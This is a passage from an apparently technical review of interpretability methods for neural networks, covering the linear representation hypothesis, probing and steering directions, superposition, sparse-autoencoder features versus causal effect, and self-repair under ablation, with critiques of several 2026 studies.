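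The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that neural networks represent features as directions in their activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature a network uses has such a direction, from a weak one, in which some do. Researchers have found directions for features including sentiment, grammatical number, political perspective and the location of places. Whether they find one can depend on how they define the feature. In a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62% to 75% accurate, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. An analyst who had tried only the colors might have concluded that the network encoded the board nonlinearly.

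The strong version of the linearity claim has clear counterexamples. Some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A direction pointing from the center of the circle toward Sunday gives Monday and Saturday the same score, so no single direction can identify the day. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" but considers linear directions useful approximations for some concepts. The weak version is hard to refute, and evidence that one concept is linear is little evidence that another is. Lee and colleagues also point out that the main mathematical arguments for linearity cover only the last layer, while researchers often probe and steer the middle layers.

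"Linear" can also mean several things. A successful probe shows only that two classes can be separated. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that this may be possible even if no consistent direction turns one class into the other. A further requirement is that adding the directions for two concepts represents their combination.

### Regressing one internal direction on others

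In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, Shou and Guan (2026) applied policy capturing to the internal representations of eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They studied jealousy of someone who does better, which psychological theory attributes mainly to that person's superiority and to how relevant the field is to one's self-image. As a control, they included the day of the week, which shouldn't affect jealousy.

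The researchers computed a direction for jealousy and for each of three cues (superiority, relevance and weekday) by taking the difference between a model's average internal states for scenarios with and without that concept. They removed from each cue's direction any component it shared with the other cues' directions. They then scored new scenarios, such as one in which a substitute baseball player watches a teammate become the star pitcher, by how far the model's state lay along each direction, and regressed the jealousy scores on the three cue scores. The fit was good in the later layers, with positive weights for superiority and relevance and almost none for weekday. The weight on relevance grew relative to the weight on superiority in deeper layers.

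The outcome in this regression is a position along an internal direction, not the model's stated judgment of jealousy. Because the outcome and the predictors are all projections of the same state, a good fit may partly reflect the angles between the directions. Removing the shared parts of the directions doesn't make the scores uncorrelated, for the same reason that G can differ from the cosine.

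Shou and Guan conclude that superiority triggers jealousy and relevance amplifies it. This is an interaction, but their regression doesn't include the product of the two cues. A good fit can't rule out an interaction, as their own labels show. On a scale from 1 to 5, they assign 5 to scenarios with both cues, 2 to superiority alone and 1 to the rest. If the four combinations are equally common, an additive formula explains 79% of the variance in these labels, even though relevance has no effect without superiority.

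Their steering experiments are better evidence that the model uses a cue, because the outcome is the model's own rating. Pushing the states along the superiority or relevance direction moved the ratings as expected, while pushing them along the weekday direction had little effect. However, weekday was the only control direction, whereas each of Laubrock's tests had 100.

### Overlapping features

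Correlated cues are also hard to separate inside the network. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. Suppose the state is h = x₁u₁ + x₂u₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of two features, and u₁ and u₂ are directions of length 1 with a cosine of .3. Reading the state along u₁ gives x₁ + .3x₂, so the measurement of the first feature includes part of the second. Steering along u₁ also changes the reading for the second feature. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) adds that a direction estimated from a limited set of examples can absorb other factors that happen to occur with the concept.

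Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to break Gemma 2 9B's states into features, then compared the features aligned with a truth probe with those that affect the model's answer. Only 12 of the 100 features best aligned with the probe were also among the 100 to which the model's "True" or "False" answer was most sensitive. Removing features that appeared on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

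The contrast is partly due to how the shared list was made, because a feature had to affect the answer to be included. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the contrast shrank to 12% against 8.5%. Their ranking by alignment also does not account for how active each feature is, much as a raw weight does not account for how much a cue varies. Taking activity into account raised the share of changed answers from 6.1% to 17.6% for sets of equal size.

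### Backup pathways

Deleting a component and checking whether the answer changes can miss a component that matters in the intact network, because other components can make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) gave this effect its name, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in many later layers of several models, although the repair was imperfect and varied a great deal. Similarly, editing a cue in a text can have little effect on the answer even if the model uses that cue, when another cue can substitute for it.

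Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many apparent backups are active all along. Instead of deleting a component's signal, they changed it in steps, described by a dose λ. At λ = 1 the signal is intact, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false statements, and at −1 it indicates the opposite answer. Within this range, the contribution of a later component r to the correct answer followed a nearly straight line:

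E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r·λ

A component with a negative γ_r is a *counterweight*. For example, if own_r is .5 and γ_r is −1.5, the component lowers the log-odds of the correct answer by 1 in the intact network and raises them by .5 once the signal is gone. If the main component contributes 4 directly, removing its signal lowers the total from 3 to .5. This drop of 2.5 understates the direct contribution of 4, even though nothing has switched on to replace it.

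Across four language models, 68 of the 81 later directions tested had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of them were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues selected directions linked to words for truth and falsity and studied mainly true-or-false judgments, so backups that do switch on may exist elsewhere. Their method can detect such a backup because its contribution would stay flat as the signal weakened and then rise. Deletion alone can't distinguish that pattern from a straight line.
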